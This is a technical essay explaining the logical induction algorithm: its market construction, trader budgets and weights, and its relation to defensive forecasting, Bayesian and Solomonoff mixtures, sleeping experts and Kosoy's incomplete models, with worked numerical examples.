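Suppose a trader buys one share of φ whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. At 49 cents it gains 51 cents if φ is true, and at 50 cents it gains 50 cents if φ is false. Whatever the price, the trader gains at least 50 cents in some world, so from day 2 onwards no price keeps that gain within MarketMaker's limit.

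A continuous version of this trader might buy one share at 49 cents, buy gradually less as the price rises to 50, and then sell gradually more until it sells a full share at 51. It trades nothing at 50 cents, so that price is safe. The range over which it switches from buying to selling can be as narrow as the trader chooses, as long as the order doesn't jump. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to seeing the prices with finite precision. They also show that the market needs some such restriction to have accurate beliefs about itself, because a sentence can refer to its own price.

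### Keeping each trader within a budget

The market must withstand every efficient trader at once, and simply adding all the traders' orders together doesn't achieve this. If one trader gains $1 a day and another loses $1 a day, their combined gain is zero, so MarketMaker has nothing to correct even though the first trader is exploiting the market. Some traders' losses can hide others' unlimited gains unless something limits the losses.

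Budgeter does this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars. For each world that is still plausible, it calculates the money the trader has left there, which is b plus the trader's net worth in that world so far. If the day's order could lose more than that, Budgeter shrinks it. For example, take a trader with a budget of $1 that is down 60 cents in some plausible world. It has 40 cents left there. If its next order could lose 80 cents in that world, Budgeter halves the order. In general, it multiplies the order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds W, of

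1 / max(1, possible loss in W ÷ money left in W).

The possible loss depends on prices that MarketMaker hasn't set yet, so this factor has to be part of the trader's formula. The factor is a continuous function of the prices, so MarketMaker can still handle the order.

Budgeter leaves the orders of a trader with budget b unchanged until one would lower the trader's net worth to −b or below in some plausible world. It shrinks that order if necessary to keep losses within b, then cancels all later orders, even if the original trader would have recovered. A trader that exploits the market has a fixed limit on its losses, so a large enough budget never affects it.

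Budgeter also brings proofs into LIA. Individual traders may look for proofs themselves, but MarketMaker does not use the deductive process. It guards against every assignment of true and false, including those that proofs have already ruled out.

A proof can still move a price. Suppose "1+1=2" costs 70 cents. Before the proof arrives, both buyers and sellers can exhaust their budgets. Afterwards, each new sale loses the seller 30 cents in every plausible world, while new purchases can't lose money. If the price stayed at 70 cents, the sellers' accounts would close one after another until only buyers were left.

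### Putting every trader into one

TradingFirm needs a list of all the efficiently computable traders, but no algorithm can tell in general which programs run in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues use the standard trick of listing every pair of a program and a polynomial, with the polynomial as the program's time limit. If the program hasn't produced a valid order for day n within that limit, its trader does nothing that day. The resulting list contains every efficiently computable trader and no others.

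There is no way to know in advance how large a budget each trader needs, so TradingFirm includes a copy of it with every whole-number budget: $1, $2, $3 and so on. The copy of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, which gives

TradingFirm's order = Σₖ Σ_b 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × (order of trader k with budget b).

TradingFirm can calculate this sum even though it has infinitely many terms. Trader k starts trading only on day k, so finitely many traders are active on any day. All of an active trader's copies above a certain budget place the same order, because the trader couldn't have lost that much yet. TradingFirm can add those copies up in one step.

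The weights keep the total loss finite. A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, so all the copies together can lose at most

Σₖ Σ_b 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × b = 1 × 2 = 2 dollars.

The budgets also reduce the influence of traders that do badly. The copies of trader k have a combined weight of 2⁻ᵏ, half of which belongs to the copy with the $1 budget. When the trader's net worth first falls to −$1 in a plausible world, that copy stops trading and the combined weight halves. It halves again at −$2, −$3 and so on.

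On each day n, LIA runs TradingFirm, which uses the past prices to build that day's formula, and then MarketMaker, which finds prices at which the formula gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Those prices are the market's beliefs for the day.

No efficiently computable trader can exploit LIA. Suppose one did. Some copy of it would have a large enough budget to trade without interference, so that copy's gains would be unlimited. TradingFirm would receive a fixed fraction of those gains, and all the other copies together could cost it at most $2, so TradingFirm's own gains would also be unlimited. But MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's total gain below $1, which is a contradiction.

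MarketMaker can handle any computable trader with continuous orders, so TradingFirm doesn't need to be efficiently computable. Because it isn't, the resulting algorithm is far too slow to use.

### Two traders and one sentence

A small example shows how the weights affect a price. Suppose only two traders are interested in φ. Trader A orders 0.9 − p shares and has weight 1/4, the combined weight of the second trader on the list. Trader B orders 0.3 − p shares and has weight 1/8, as the third trader would. MarketMaker looks for a price at which their orders cancel:

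¼ × (0.9 − p) + ⅛ × (0.3 − p) = 0, so p = 0.70.

At 70 cents, A's weighted order is to buy 0.05 shares, and B's is to sell 0.05. If φ is true, A gains 1.5 cents and B loses 1.5 cents. If φ is false, A loses 3.5 cents and B gains 3.5 cents. Their combined gain is zero in either case.

Doubling A's weight to 1/2 would raise the price to 78 cents, and so would halving B's weight, because the price depends only on the ratio of the weights. LIA never raises a trader's weight, but it would halve B's if B's possible losses reached another whole dollar.

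In this simplified example, the price is a weighted average of the two traders' opinions, 90 cents and 30 cents, but a trader in LIA may have no opinion about φ. It might only compare the price of φ with that of another sentence, or trade bundles of many sentences. MarketMaker has to find prices for all the sentences together, and in general these prices aren't averages of traders' opinions.

### How much a trader can win

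The criterion requires each trader's gains to be bounded but says nothing about how large they may be. For LIA, the proof gives a number. In any plausible world, MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's total gain below $1, and the other copies lose at most $2 between them. The weighted gain of any one copy must therefore be less than $3:

2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × (gain of trader k with budget b) < 3.

So trader k with budget b never gains more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars, however long it trades.

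This bound limits how often LIA can misprice a pattern at a loss. For example, a trader like the patient one that bet on slow theorems never risks as much as $1 and makes at least 10 cents whenever a share settles. Its copy with a $1 budget therefore trades without interference, and the bound applies with b = 1.

| Trader's place on the list | Limit on its gains | Limit on the number of 10-cent profits |
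|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | 120 |
| 10 | $6,144 | 61,440 |
| 20 | $6,291,456 | about 63 million |
| 100 | about $7.6 × 10³⁰ | about 7.6 × 10³¹ |

The limit applies to completed profits, but it doesn't set a deadline for the last one. While a trader waits for its share to settle, it can't take advantage of other mistakes, so the market may misprice the same pattern many times without losing money to that trader. The patient trader, for example, didn't complete its fourth trade until day 65,536.

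The limit also doubles with each place on the list, and the order of the list is arbitrary. Moving a trader up the list lowers its limit and raises the limits of the traders it pushes down. Another logical inductor might not have this limit, because the limit comes from the way LIA works and not from the logical induction criterion.

### What was already known

MarketMaker's central idea is at least a decade older than LIA. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) studies a game in which a Forecaster gives the probability of an event, a Skeptic bets against the forecast, and Reality decides whether the event happens. In each round, Skeptic first announces a continuous function S(p), the number of tickets it will buy if the forecast is p. Forecaster then chooses p. Finally, Reality chooses y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and Skeptic's capital changes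 by S(p) × (y − p).

Vovk and colleagues prove that Forecaster can keep Skeptic's capital from ever increasing, whatever Reality does. If S(p) is zero for some p, Forecaster chooses that p. Otherwise, Forecaster chooses 1 if S is always positive and 0 if S is always negative. MarketMaker prices a single sentence the same way.

An example from the statistician Philip Dawid shows why the function must be continuous. The forecaster faces an opponent, called Reality, that makes the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevents it otherwise. No forecasts can look right against this opponent if the test may treat 49.99% and 50% completely differently. Defensive forecasts approach 50%, and a test that measures them with only finite precision can't detect the problem.

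According to *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), Levin had essentially introduced the continuous version of defensive forecasting earlier, and Kakade and Foster rediscovered it, as did Takemura's group. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2007) extended the method to experts who "second-guess" the forecaster, meaning that their advice depends continuously on the forecast. In much the same way, the trades that traders make in LIA depend continuously on the day's prices.

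Existing results also covered the step from one sentence to many. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* covers forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. *Predictions as statements and decisions* presents a more general lemma, and Takemura obtained the first version of it in 2004. The lemma allows the outcomes to form any compact metric space. Every finite set can be treated as one, so an outcome can be a complete assignment of true and false to a list of m sentences. For these outcomes, Takemura's lemma already implies that for any continuous trader, there are prices at which it can't profit.

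The method is also practical in simple cases. Vovk and colleagues used it to build a forecasting algorithm, K29, from bets against badly calibrated forecasts, such as 30% forecasts for events that happen half the time. They found each forecast by halving the interval from 0 to 1 ten times. On 1,000 random bits, K29's forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which roughly follows the share of ones so far. When they then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones, K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros and rose again during the ones, staying around 50% for a while on the way up.

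The quality of defensive forecasts depends on which bets they defend against. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) considers a forecaster who only has to make the average forecast match the average outcome. Under the defensive method, this forecaster repeats the previous outcome every time, which keeps the error in the average to at most 1/T after T rounds. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, these forecasts are wrong in every round after the first, but their average still nearly matches the average outcome. LIA couldn't keep making this mistake, because one of its traders bets on alternation.

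Garrabrant and colleagues compare their approach to a 2012 learning algorithm by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock that also uses a prediction market, but they don't cite the work on defensive forecasting. They added a way to apply the idea to logic, and theorems about which logical patterns the resulting prices must learn. In defensive forecasting, Skeptic's bets pay out at the end of each round, so its capital is always a single number. A bet on a mathematical sentence may take an unpredictable time to settle, or never settle, so Budgeter has to track a trader's money separately in every plausible world.

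### Could every logical inductor be a market?

LIA computes its prices by simulating traders. Another algorithm might satisfy the criterion without simulating any, but its prices could still have come from a market.

The argument starts with one trader that has a limited budget and a counter-trader that always places the opposite order. Their orders cancel at the logical inductor's prices, so those prices balance the market. The counter-trader loses whatever the original trader gains. Since the original trader doesn't exploit the prices, its gains are bounded, and the counter-trader can keep trading forever on a finite budget. If it did exploit them, the counter-trader would eventually run out of money and the argument would fail.

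The counter-trader must oppose every efficiently computable trader at once. Each trader's gains are bounded, but infinitely many bounded gains can add up to an unlimited total. LIA's weights might not prevent this, because a trader may gain far more against a different logical inductor than against LIA. Each trader therefore needs a weight small enough to keep the sum of the weighted gains finite. Such weights always exist, even if no algorithm can calculate them.

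Opposite orders cancel at any prices, so they don't single out the logical inductor's prices. To do that, the counter-trader can also order q − p shares of each sentence in play, where q is the logical inductor's price and p is the price on offer. These extra orders are zero only when p equals q. But the counter-trader must already have the logical inductor's prices to place them, so the argument gives no new way of finding those prices. It also doesn't show that a logical inductor must have anything resembling traders inside it.

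## How can it use a pattern without modelling the rest of the world?

LIA combines many small programs, called traders. In the best-known way of combining programs, the Bayesian one, each program must be a world model that assigns a probability to everything the learner may observe. A trader does not need a full world model. This difference matters most when a learner predicts one part of its observations well but is badly wrong about the rest.

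### Averaging whole world models

A **Bayesian mixture** gives each hypothesis a starting weight and predicts with the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to what happened. It then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

*A simple explanation of incomplete models* uses the example of a stage magician who keeps tossing coins, perhaps switching between trick coins. Ten friends at the table each offer odds on the next toss. Suppose exactly one knows the trick, but the learner doesn't know which. The learner can give each friend a starting weight of 1/10 and update the weights with Bayes' rule.

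The mixture's probability for the whole run of tosses is then at least a tenth of the informed friend's. The usual measure of surprise, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the probability of what happened. The mixture's total surprise therefore exceeds the informed friend's by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, however long the show lasts. For a hypothesis with starting weight w, the limit is log₂(1/w). Because this limit is fixed, the mixture can't keep repeating a mistake that adds substantially to the excess each time.

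Here realizability means that one of the friends knows the trick. If none of them does, the limit of 3.3 bits still holds, but only relative to the friend who predicts best overall, and even that friend may predict badly.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff extended the mixture to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Roughly speaking, Solomonoff's predictor M gives a string of bits x the probability

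M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Each extra bit in a program halves its weight, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. If the observations come from a computable probability distribution, M's probability for the next bit converges to the true one with probability 1. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane call M "arguably the gold standard predictor" in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011).

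No algorithm can compute M, however. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with a mixture of this sort, does reasonably well in every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so it could never be part of one. Smaller mixtures have a milder version of the problem. A forecaster of this kind always needs more computation than any of its hypotheses (Kosoy 2017, *Forecasting using incomplete models*), so realizability requires a world simpler than the forecaster.

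### A true pattern that the mixture throws away

Take a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 1. The odd-numbered bits follow no pattern that the learner can find, but half of them are 1. The sequence might begin 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1.

The learner has two hypotheses. Under H1, every bit is a fair coin toss. Under H2, every even bit is certain to be 1, and each odd bit has a 99% chance of being 1. H2 captures the whole pattern but is badly wrong about the odd bits. H1 has the right odds for the odd bits but misses the pattern.

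Under H1, any particular pair of bits has probability ½ × ½ = 0.25. Under H2, the pair "1 1" has probability 0.99 and the pair "0 1" has probability 0.01. A pair that starts with 1 therefore multiplies H2's odds against H1 by 0.99/0.25 = 3.96, and a pair that starts with 0 multiplies them by 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. The two kinds of pair are equally common, so the average factor per pair is

√(3.96 × 0.04) ≈ 0.4.

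If the two hypotheses start with equal weights, H2's odds are about 1 in 10,000 after ten pairs and about 1 in 10⁴⁰ after a hundred. The mixture ends up giving each even bit a 50% chance of being 1, although H2 predicted these bits correctly from the start.

Now suppose the mixture's probabilities are market prices. A trader buys one share of "the next bit is 1" before every even-numbered bit and does nothing before the odd-numbered ones. The first four pairs go as follows.

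| Pair | Odd bit | Price of "the even bit is 1" | H2's odds against H1 after the pair | Trader's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.83 | 3.96 | $0.17 |
| 2 | 0 | $0.54 | 0.16 | $0.63 |
| 3 | 0 | $0.50 | 0.006 | $1.13 |
| 4 | 1 | $0.51 | 0.025 | $1.62 |

Every share the trader buys pays $1. It never has more than the price of one share at risk, and it soon earns about 50 cents a pair, so it exploits these prices. A logical inductor given the same bits would have to learn to price the even ones near $1.

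The mixture is right to favour H1, which predicts the sequence as a whole better than H2, with an average surprise of 2 bits per pair against 3.3. Each even bit doubles H2's odds against H1, but each odd bit cuts them to a fifth on average. The mixture has only one weight for H2, so it can't use H2's predictions for the even bits without also using those for the odd bits. If H2 made a smaller mistake, giving each odd bit a 90% chance of being 1, its odds would grow by a factor of 1.2 per pair and the mixture would come to favour it. The mixture would then get the even bits right but give every odd bit a 90% chance of being 1 forever.

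### Small experts

Garrabrant and colleagues attribute part of their framework's success to a principle they call "Keep the experts small". In the usual methods for combining experts, each expert predicts the world, and a master algorithm rewards accuracy and penalises complexity. LIA's traders instead receive the combined prediction and bet only against the parts they can improve.

The trader in the table shows why it matters that experts see the combined prediction. It doesn't trade on the odd bits, so it accepts whatever price the market sets for them, and its net worth doesn't depend on how they turn out. H2 is ruined because it has to supply a number for every odd bit.

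Several simple traders can also price a whole sequence correctly when none of them has a model of it. Suppose a second trader buys odd bits when they cost less than 50 cents and sells them when they cost more. Together, the two traders push the price of even bits towards $1 and the price of odd bits towards 50 cents, which are the right prices.

LIA learns the pattern in the even bits because the list of all efficient traders includes one that bets only on those bits. It doesn't separate H2's good predictions from its bad ones. A trader that bet according to H2 on every bit would lose its budget on the odd bits, much as H2 loses its weight. A Bayesian might fairly ask for a longer list of hypotheses too.

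### Can a Bayesian add the missing hypothesis?

The obvious hypothesis to add is H3, under which the even bits are certain to be 1 and the odd bits are fair coin tosses. H3's odds against H1 double with every pair, whatever the odd bit is, and reach 1,024 to 1 after ten pairs. With H3 included, the mixture learns the pattern quickly, and nobody could predict this sequence any better. The example is therefore a problem for the mixture of two hypotheses but not for Bayesian learning in general.

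H3 works because fair odds happen to be right for the odd bits. But giving fair odds is a definite prediction, which is different from having no opinion. *A simple explanation of incomplete models* gives an example in which filling the gaps with fair odds goes wrong. Of the friends at the magic show, Carl knows only that the even tosses always come up heads, and Joe knows only that the odd tosses come up heads 60% of the time. The learner turns each friend into a full hypothesis by using 50% wherever that friend has no opinion.

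Compared with a hypothesis that gives every toss 50%, Carl's hypothesis gains a factor of 2 per pair and Joe's gains an average factor of only 1.02. Joe's odds against Carl therefore roughly halve with every pair. The mixture soon gives Joe almost no weight and predicts about 50% for every odd toss, even though Joe's advice was correct. Two traders with the same knowledge wouldn't compete like this, because they would earn money on different tosses.

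The learner can repair the mixture by treating every pair of friends as a hypothesis, in which one predicts the odd tosses and the other the even ones. One of the pairs is then exactly right, so realizability holds again. Ten friends make 100 pairs. The learner doesn't need much more data, because a starting weight of 1/100 only raises the limit on extra surprise from 3.3 bits to 6.6. But it has ten times as many hypotheses to evaluate. If the tosses fell into ten kinds, it would need ten billion combinations, while 100 specialists would cover every friend on every kind.

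*A simple explanation of incomplete models* recommends partial models only to reasoners who don't have time to consider all the combinations. With more time, a reasoner should try to merge partial models into complete hypotheses, because a learner with complete hypotheses needs fewer observations.

### Experts that may stay silent

Another repair keeps the weights but lets a hypothesis decline to predict. Researchers in online learning call such hypotheses **sleeping experts**. *Subsequence induction draft* applies the idea to a time-limited version of Solomonoff's mixture. When a program makes no prediction about a bit, the algorithm treats it as having given the mixture's own probability, so the program's weight stays the same whatever the bit turns out to be.

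In the half-patterned sequence, let S be an expert that predicts a 1 with certainty on even bits and sleeps on odd ones. S and H1 start with equal weights. S needs no prediction for odd bits, because only H1 is awake then, so the mixture predicts 50% and neither weight changes. On even bits, the mixture's probability of a 1 is 75% at first, then 83%, 90% and 94%, because the ratio of S's weight to H1's doubles after each even bit.

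The draft's guarantee applies to any fast enough program. On the bits the program chooses to predict, the algorithm's total surprise exceeds the program's by at most a fixed amount. The algorithm works only under a restrictive condition on running times.

These experts are close precursors of the traders. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes an earlier algorithm, inspired by Solomonoff's, that failed the Benford test. To pass, an algorithm must give the right long-run frequency for a set of mathematical sentences that look random, whatever the other sentences are like. According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, a much cleaner algorithm followed in November 2015, which used sleeping experts and passed the test.

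Traders have even more freedom than sleeping experts, which must state a probability whenever they are awake. A trader can instead bet on a relation between probabilities, like those in Affine Coherence.

### Solomonoff's predictor on half a pattern

A mixture over all programs already contains H3, every pairing of Joe with Carl, and much else, so it might not need silent experts. But Solomonoff's theorem assumes that the whole sequence comes from a computable distribution. If the odd bits come from somewhere else, there is no guarantee for the even bits either.

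Lattimore and colleagues answered a question about such sequences that experts had failed to answer for six years. In their main example, each even bit copies the odd bit before it, and the odd bits are arbitrary. They say any child would quickly learn to predict the even bits. Recognising handwritten characters has the same structure. A simple rule may give the correct label for each image, even if no simple rule determines which image comes next.

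Some programs print a string and then halt or loop forever without printing more, so M's probabilities for the next bit being 0 and being 1 add up to less than 1. The missing probability is in effect M's probability that the sequence will stop. If M gives 2% to a 0 and 58% to a 1, the other 40% is missing. The normalised version of M divides both probabilities by their total, so it gives a 1 a probability of 58/60, or about 97%.

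The main theorem concerns a computable rule that takes the bits so far and either predicts the next one or abstains. Suppose the rule predicts infinitely often and is always right when it does. Then, on the bits the rule predicts, the normalised predictor's probability for the correct bit converges to 1, whatever the other bits are.

The proof compares programs that get a selected bit right with programs that get it wrong. Because the rule is computable, one can detect a program's first wrong bit and cut off its output there. The truncated program then behaves like one that prints a finite string and stops. Flipping the last bit of that string hardly changes the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops, so the wrong continuation has about as much weight as the programs that print the correct string and stop. A theorem of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky shows that, as a share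 of the weight of all programs whose output begins with the correct string, the weight of those that stop there goes to zero. The wrong continuation's share therefore goes to zero too.

Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence in which every even bit copies the one before, yet the unnormalised M's probability for the even bits doesn't converge to 1. They choose the odd bits so that M keeps assigning substantial probability to the sequence stopping. M still assigns the correct bit a higher probability than the wrong one, so a learner that only had to name the likelier bit would do well.

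This is a strong result for the Bayesian side. The normalised predictor finds the pattern without realizability, and nobody has to anticipate the odd bits. The rule behind the pattern can also take any amount of time to compute, whereas a logical inductor's traders must be efficient. But the normalised predictor is as uncomputable as M, so no agent could run it. The theorem also requires a rule with no exceptions. Lattimore and colleagues left open what happens if, for example, the even bits are 1 only nine times in ten, and they had no bound on how long learning takes.

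In *Sleeping experts in the reflective Solomonoff prior*, Chiang and Wyeth let hypotheses see the mixture by using a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the device. A hypothesis can then abstain by copying the mixture's prediction. Chiang and Wyeth consider a series of experts that each predict one stretch of the sequence. The mixture's total surprise exceeds the experts' combined surprise by at most an amount that depends on the complexity of the experts and the switching times. They argue that the ordinary predictor can use such experts only in a weaker way, though they don't prove that it lacks the full property. Neither a reflective oracle nor M is available to a real agent, but the oracle gives hypotheses the same freedom to abstain as LIA's traders, who can accept the market's price.

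### Hypotheses that leave things out

Kosoy allows a hypothesis to leave parts of the world unspecified. An ordinary hypothesis is a single probability distribution over infinite sequences of observations, while an **incomplete model** is a convex set of such distributions and is correct if the set contains the true one.

For the half-patterned sequence, let E be the set of all distributions under which every even bit is certain to be 1. E contains H2 and H3, along with distributions in which the odd bits are all 0 or encode a novel. Unlike H3, E does not constrain the odd bits.

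A set of distributions is convex if every weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. E is convex because if two distributions both make it certain that the even bits are 1, so does any weighted average of them.

Incomplete models can also restrict an observation without singling out certain times. Suppose each observation is 0, 1, 2 or 3. A model might require the next observation to be odd without specifying whether it is 1 or 3. In another of Kosoy's examples, the possible observations are 0, 1 and 2, and each must have a probability of at least 10%. This model describes any process, without restriction, seen through a noisy sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

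Several incomplete models can be correct at once. E is one correct model of the half-patterned sequence. If the odd bits are fair coin tosses, the set of all distributions in which they are fair is another. Giving one Bayesian hypothesis more weight leaves less for the others, but a forecast can satisfy both of these models.

### How bets enforce an incomplete model

Kosoy's forecaster works like a logical inductor for observations. Each day it announces a probability distribution over the entire future, and traders, which Kosoy calls gamblers, bet against it. Each bet pays an amount that depends on what happens, and its price is its average payout under the forecast. As in LIA, the bet may depend on the forecast, but only continuously.

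Suppose a share of "the next even bit is 1" costs 80 cents. The share is worth $1 under every distribution in E, so a trader who believes only E should buy it.

Such a bet exists for every convex model. If the forecast lies outside the model's set of distributions, the Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees that some function f has a higher average payout under every distribution in the set than under the forecast. In two dimensions, this means drawing a straight line that separates a point from a convex shape. A trader can buy f at the forecast's price and expect a profit whichever distribution in the set is true.

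Without convexity, there might be no such bet. Suppose the claim is that the even bits are either all 1 or all 0, and the forecast gives each case a 50% chance. A bet that gains in one case must lose as much in the other, so no bet has a positive expected profit in both. This happens because the forecast is an average of two distributions that the claim permits.

The bets must also shrink smoothly as the forecast improves. For each model and each tolerance ε, Kosoy constructs a trader that does nothing while the forecast is within ε of the model. When the forecast is at a greater distance r, the trader's bet has a size of at most r − ε and an expected profit of at least

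½ × (r − ε) × r.

The expected profit is therefore at least ε/2 for each unit of size.

A trader with an expected profit can still lose many times in a row. In the sensor example, suppose the forecast gives the observation 0 a probability of 5%, while the true probability is 10%. A share of "the next observation is 0" costs 5 cents and pays 10 cents on average, but it is worthless nine times out of ten. The trader therefore places new bets only when its earlier ones are nearly settled, like the patient trader that bet on slow theorems. Kosoy proves that the trader then has zero probability of falling into unlimited debt. If the sizes of its bets add up to infinity, it makes an unlimited profit with probability 1.

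The forecaster combines the traders into one, as LIA does, and then makes a forecast that puts all its probability on sequences where the combined bet pays the most. A fixed point theorem guarantees that such a forecast exists. The price of the bet is its average payout under the forecast, so it equals the highest possible payout, and no sequence of observations can yield a profit.

The sizes of each trader's bets must therefore add up to a finite total whenever its model is correct, so in the long run the forecast must stay within the trader's tolerance of the model. With one trader for each of the tolerances ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the distance between the forecast and the model must go to zero.

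### How close the forecast gets

Kosoy's convergence theorem starts from any countable list of incomplete models. There is a single forecaster such that, if any model on the list is correct, then with probability 1

distance(forecast on day n, what the model allows given the first n observations) → 0.

The forecaster doesn't need information about which models are correct. The theorem resembles a classical result for Bayesian learners, but its notion of convergence is weaker because of how Kosoy measures distance.

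The measure is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, also known as the earth mover's distance. It looks for the function whose average differs most between two distributions:

d(μ, ν) = the largest value of (average of f under μ) − (average of f under ν).

A function f counts only if its largest absolute value plus its steepest slope is at most 1. The slope depends on the distance between two sequences of observations, and Kosoy treats sequences as close if they first differ far in the future.

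After a thousand bits, all the sequences still possible agree on their first thousand bits. If distances were always counted from the first bit, these sequences would all be extremely close together, and every forecast, even a terrible one, would appear to converge. Kosoy therefore resets the scale every day. In the bit example, two sequences that differ on the next bit are at distance 1, and the distance halves for each further bit on which they agree.

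A mistake about the near future then counts for much more than the same mistake about the distant future. Suppose the next bit is even-numbered, and the forecast gives it a 90% chance of being 1 but otherwise fits E. The forecast's distance from E is about 0.067. If the mistake is instead about the even bit ten places later, the distance is about 0.0001. The scale is adjustable, and it effectively sets how far ahead the forecast has to be reliable.

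For the half-patterned sequence, the theorem implies that the forecaster's probability of a 1 on the next even bit converges to 1, as does its probability for an even bit any fixed number of places ahead, such as a hundred. This doesn't imply that the forecaster ever becomes confident that all future even bits will be 1. A Bayesian learner with the true distribution among its hypotheses does eventually make reliable forecasts about the whole infinite future, because its forecasts converge to the true distribution in total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.

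Kosoy also sets aside how much computation the forecasts need. *On the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers* describes the method as a generalisation of Bayesian inference that seems much harder to compute. A Bayesian with a modest number of fast hypotheses only has to update their weights, whereas the market has to find a fixed point. With incomplete models, the learner doesn't have to describe the whole world, but combining them takes more computation than averaging.

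### Observations that no program generates

A Bayesian can handle random odd bits. No program can output the results of real coin tosses, but the probability distribution of a fair coin is easy to compute, and H3 uses it. The odd bits would be much harder to handle if the nth one were 1 when the nth computer program eventually halts and 0 when it runs forever. No program can generate these bits, so Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't apply to the sequence.

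Kosoy's theorem does apply, because it doesn't require the true distribution to be computable. E is correct whatever the odd bits are, so the forecasts for the even bits still converge. This holds even if an opponent chooses each odd bit after seeing the forecast. Kosoy describes this setting as partly realizable, because the world has to satisfy one of the models but is otherwise unrestricted.

The original definition of a logical inductor doesn't go this far. Garrabrant and colleagues note that some of the market's basic sentences could stand for the bits of a webcam image while others remain mathematical, so that a single market would learn about both. They didn't develop the idea, and it conflicts with their requirement that the deductive process be computable. A trader with enough time can rerun the deductive process to find out what has been proved so far, but it can't recompute what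 a webcam recorded.

The definition needs only a small change. The deductive process reveals the observed bits as they arrive, and each trader receives that process's output as input. The trader's time limit becomes polynomial in the day number plus the total length of the input it has received. LIA's construction carries over with corresponding changes. The trader that bets on the even bits doesn't need this input, since it places the same orders whatever the odd bits are, but a trader that adjusts its bets to what the camera has shown so far generally will.

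## Does it end up with a complete world model anyway?

A trader in LIA can be useful even if it exploits only one regularity, and the logical induction criterion doesn't require any trader to model mathematics as a whole. Yet Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a logical inductor ran forever, its prices would approach a single probability distribution over all the consistent ways to fill the gaps in its theory. This distribution seems to be the complete world model that small traders were supposed to make unnecessary.

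### Every price converges

The price of each sentence φ approaches a final value, P∞(φ), by the **Convergence** theorem. Suppose instead that the price keeps falling to 40 cents and climbing back to 60. A trader buys one share at 40 cents, sells it at 60 and starts again. Each round earns 20 cents whether or not φ is true, and even if nobody can ever prove or refute it. The trader never risks more than the 40 cents it paid for its first share, so it exploits the market.

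The trader only has to wait for the price to swing, not predict when it will. If a price doesn't converge, then for some level p and margin ε it drops below p − ε infinitely often and rises above p + ε infinitely often. These two numbers can be fractions written into the trader's code. Nobody needs to know in advance which fractions are right, because the efficiently computable traders include one for every pair.

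The trader in the formal proof always holds between zero and one share, which limits its risk. To keep its orders continuous, it starts buying when the price falls below p − ε/2 and has bought a whole share by p − ε. It sells in the same gradual way on the other side. Every fraction of a share therefore changes hands at a price at least ε/2 better than p, and the trader's cash is always at least

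−p + (ε/2) × (total number of shares bought and sold so far).

Each full swing adds two to that total, so the cash grows without limit.

### The final prices fit together

Convergence alone would allow final prices that contradict one another. In 1964 Haim Gaifman showed that the prices come from a genuine probability distribution if they meet three conditions:

- every sentence that the theory proves costs $1;
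- every sentence that it refutes costs nothing;
- if the theory proves that φ and ψ can't both be true, then "φ or ψ" costs as much as φ and ψ together.

A trader like the one that kept buying "1+1=2" enforces the first condition, and a similar seller enforces the second. For the third, suppose the final prices are 30 cents for φ, 40 cents for ψ and 60 cents for "φ or ψ". A trader waits until the current prices are close to these values and the deductive process has shown that φ and ψ exclude each other. Every day after that, it sells one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 70 cents and buys one share of "φ or ψ" for 60. In every plausible world, the share it holds is worth what it owes on the other two, so it keeps the 10 cents. If "φ or ψ" cost 80 cents, the opposite trades would earn the same profit. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues compare the proof to a standard Dutch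 book argument expressed in terms of traders.

The resulting theorem is called **Limit Coherence**. A completion of Peano arithmetic is a consistent theory that extends it and decides every sentence, including those that arithmetic leaves open. Limit Coherence says that the final prices define a probability distribution over all the completions, with

Pr(φ is true in the completion) = P∞(φ).

This distribution gives a probability to every claim in the language and every combination of claims, so it is a complete world model for arithmetic.

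Traders who know very little can produce a complete world model because each of Gaifman's conditions involves at most three sentences. For each way of violating a condition, some trader watches only the sentences involved. Once no lasting violations remain, the prices form a probability distribution, even though no individual trader had one. The deductive process also doesn't have to supply the meanings of the sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues note that LIA could receive only messages such as "#92305 or #19666 is true".

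### Why undecidable sentences stay uncertain

A coherent distribution could still put all its probability on one completion of the theory and so be certain about every undecidable sentence. The **Non-Dogmatism** theorem rules this out. If the theory doesn't refute φ, the final price of φ is above $0, and if the theory doesn't prove φ, the final price is below $1.

Suppose the price of an undecidable sentence φ falls towards zero. A trader with $1 buys one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, a third at 12.5 cents, and so on.

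| Shares bought | Total spent | Net worth where φ is true | Net worth where φ is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| 2 | $0.75 | +$1.25 | −$0.75 |
| 3 | $0.875 | +$2.125 | −$0.875 |
| 10 | $0.999 | +$9.001 | −$0.999 |

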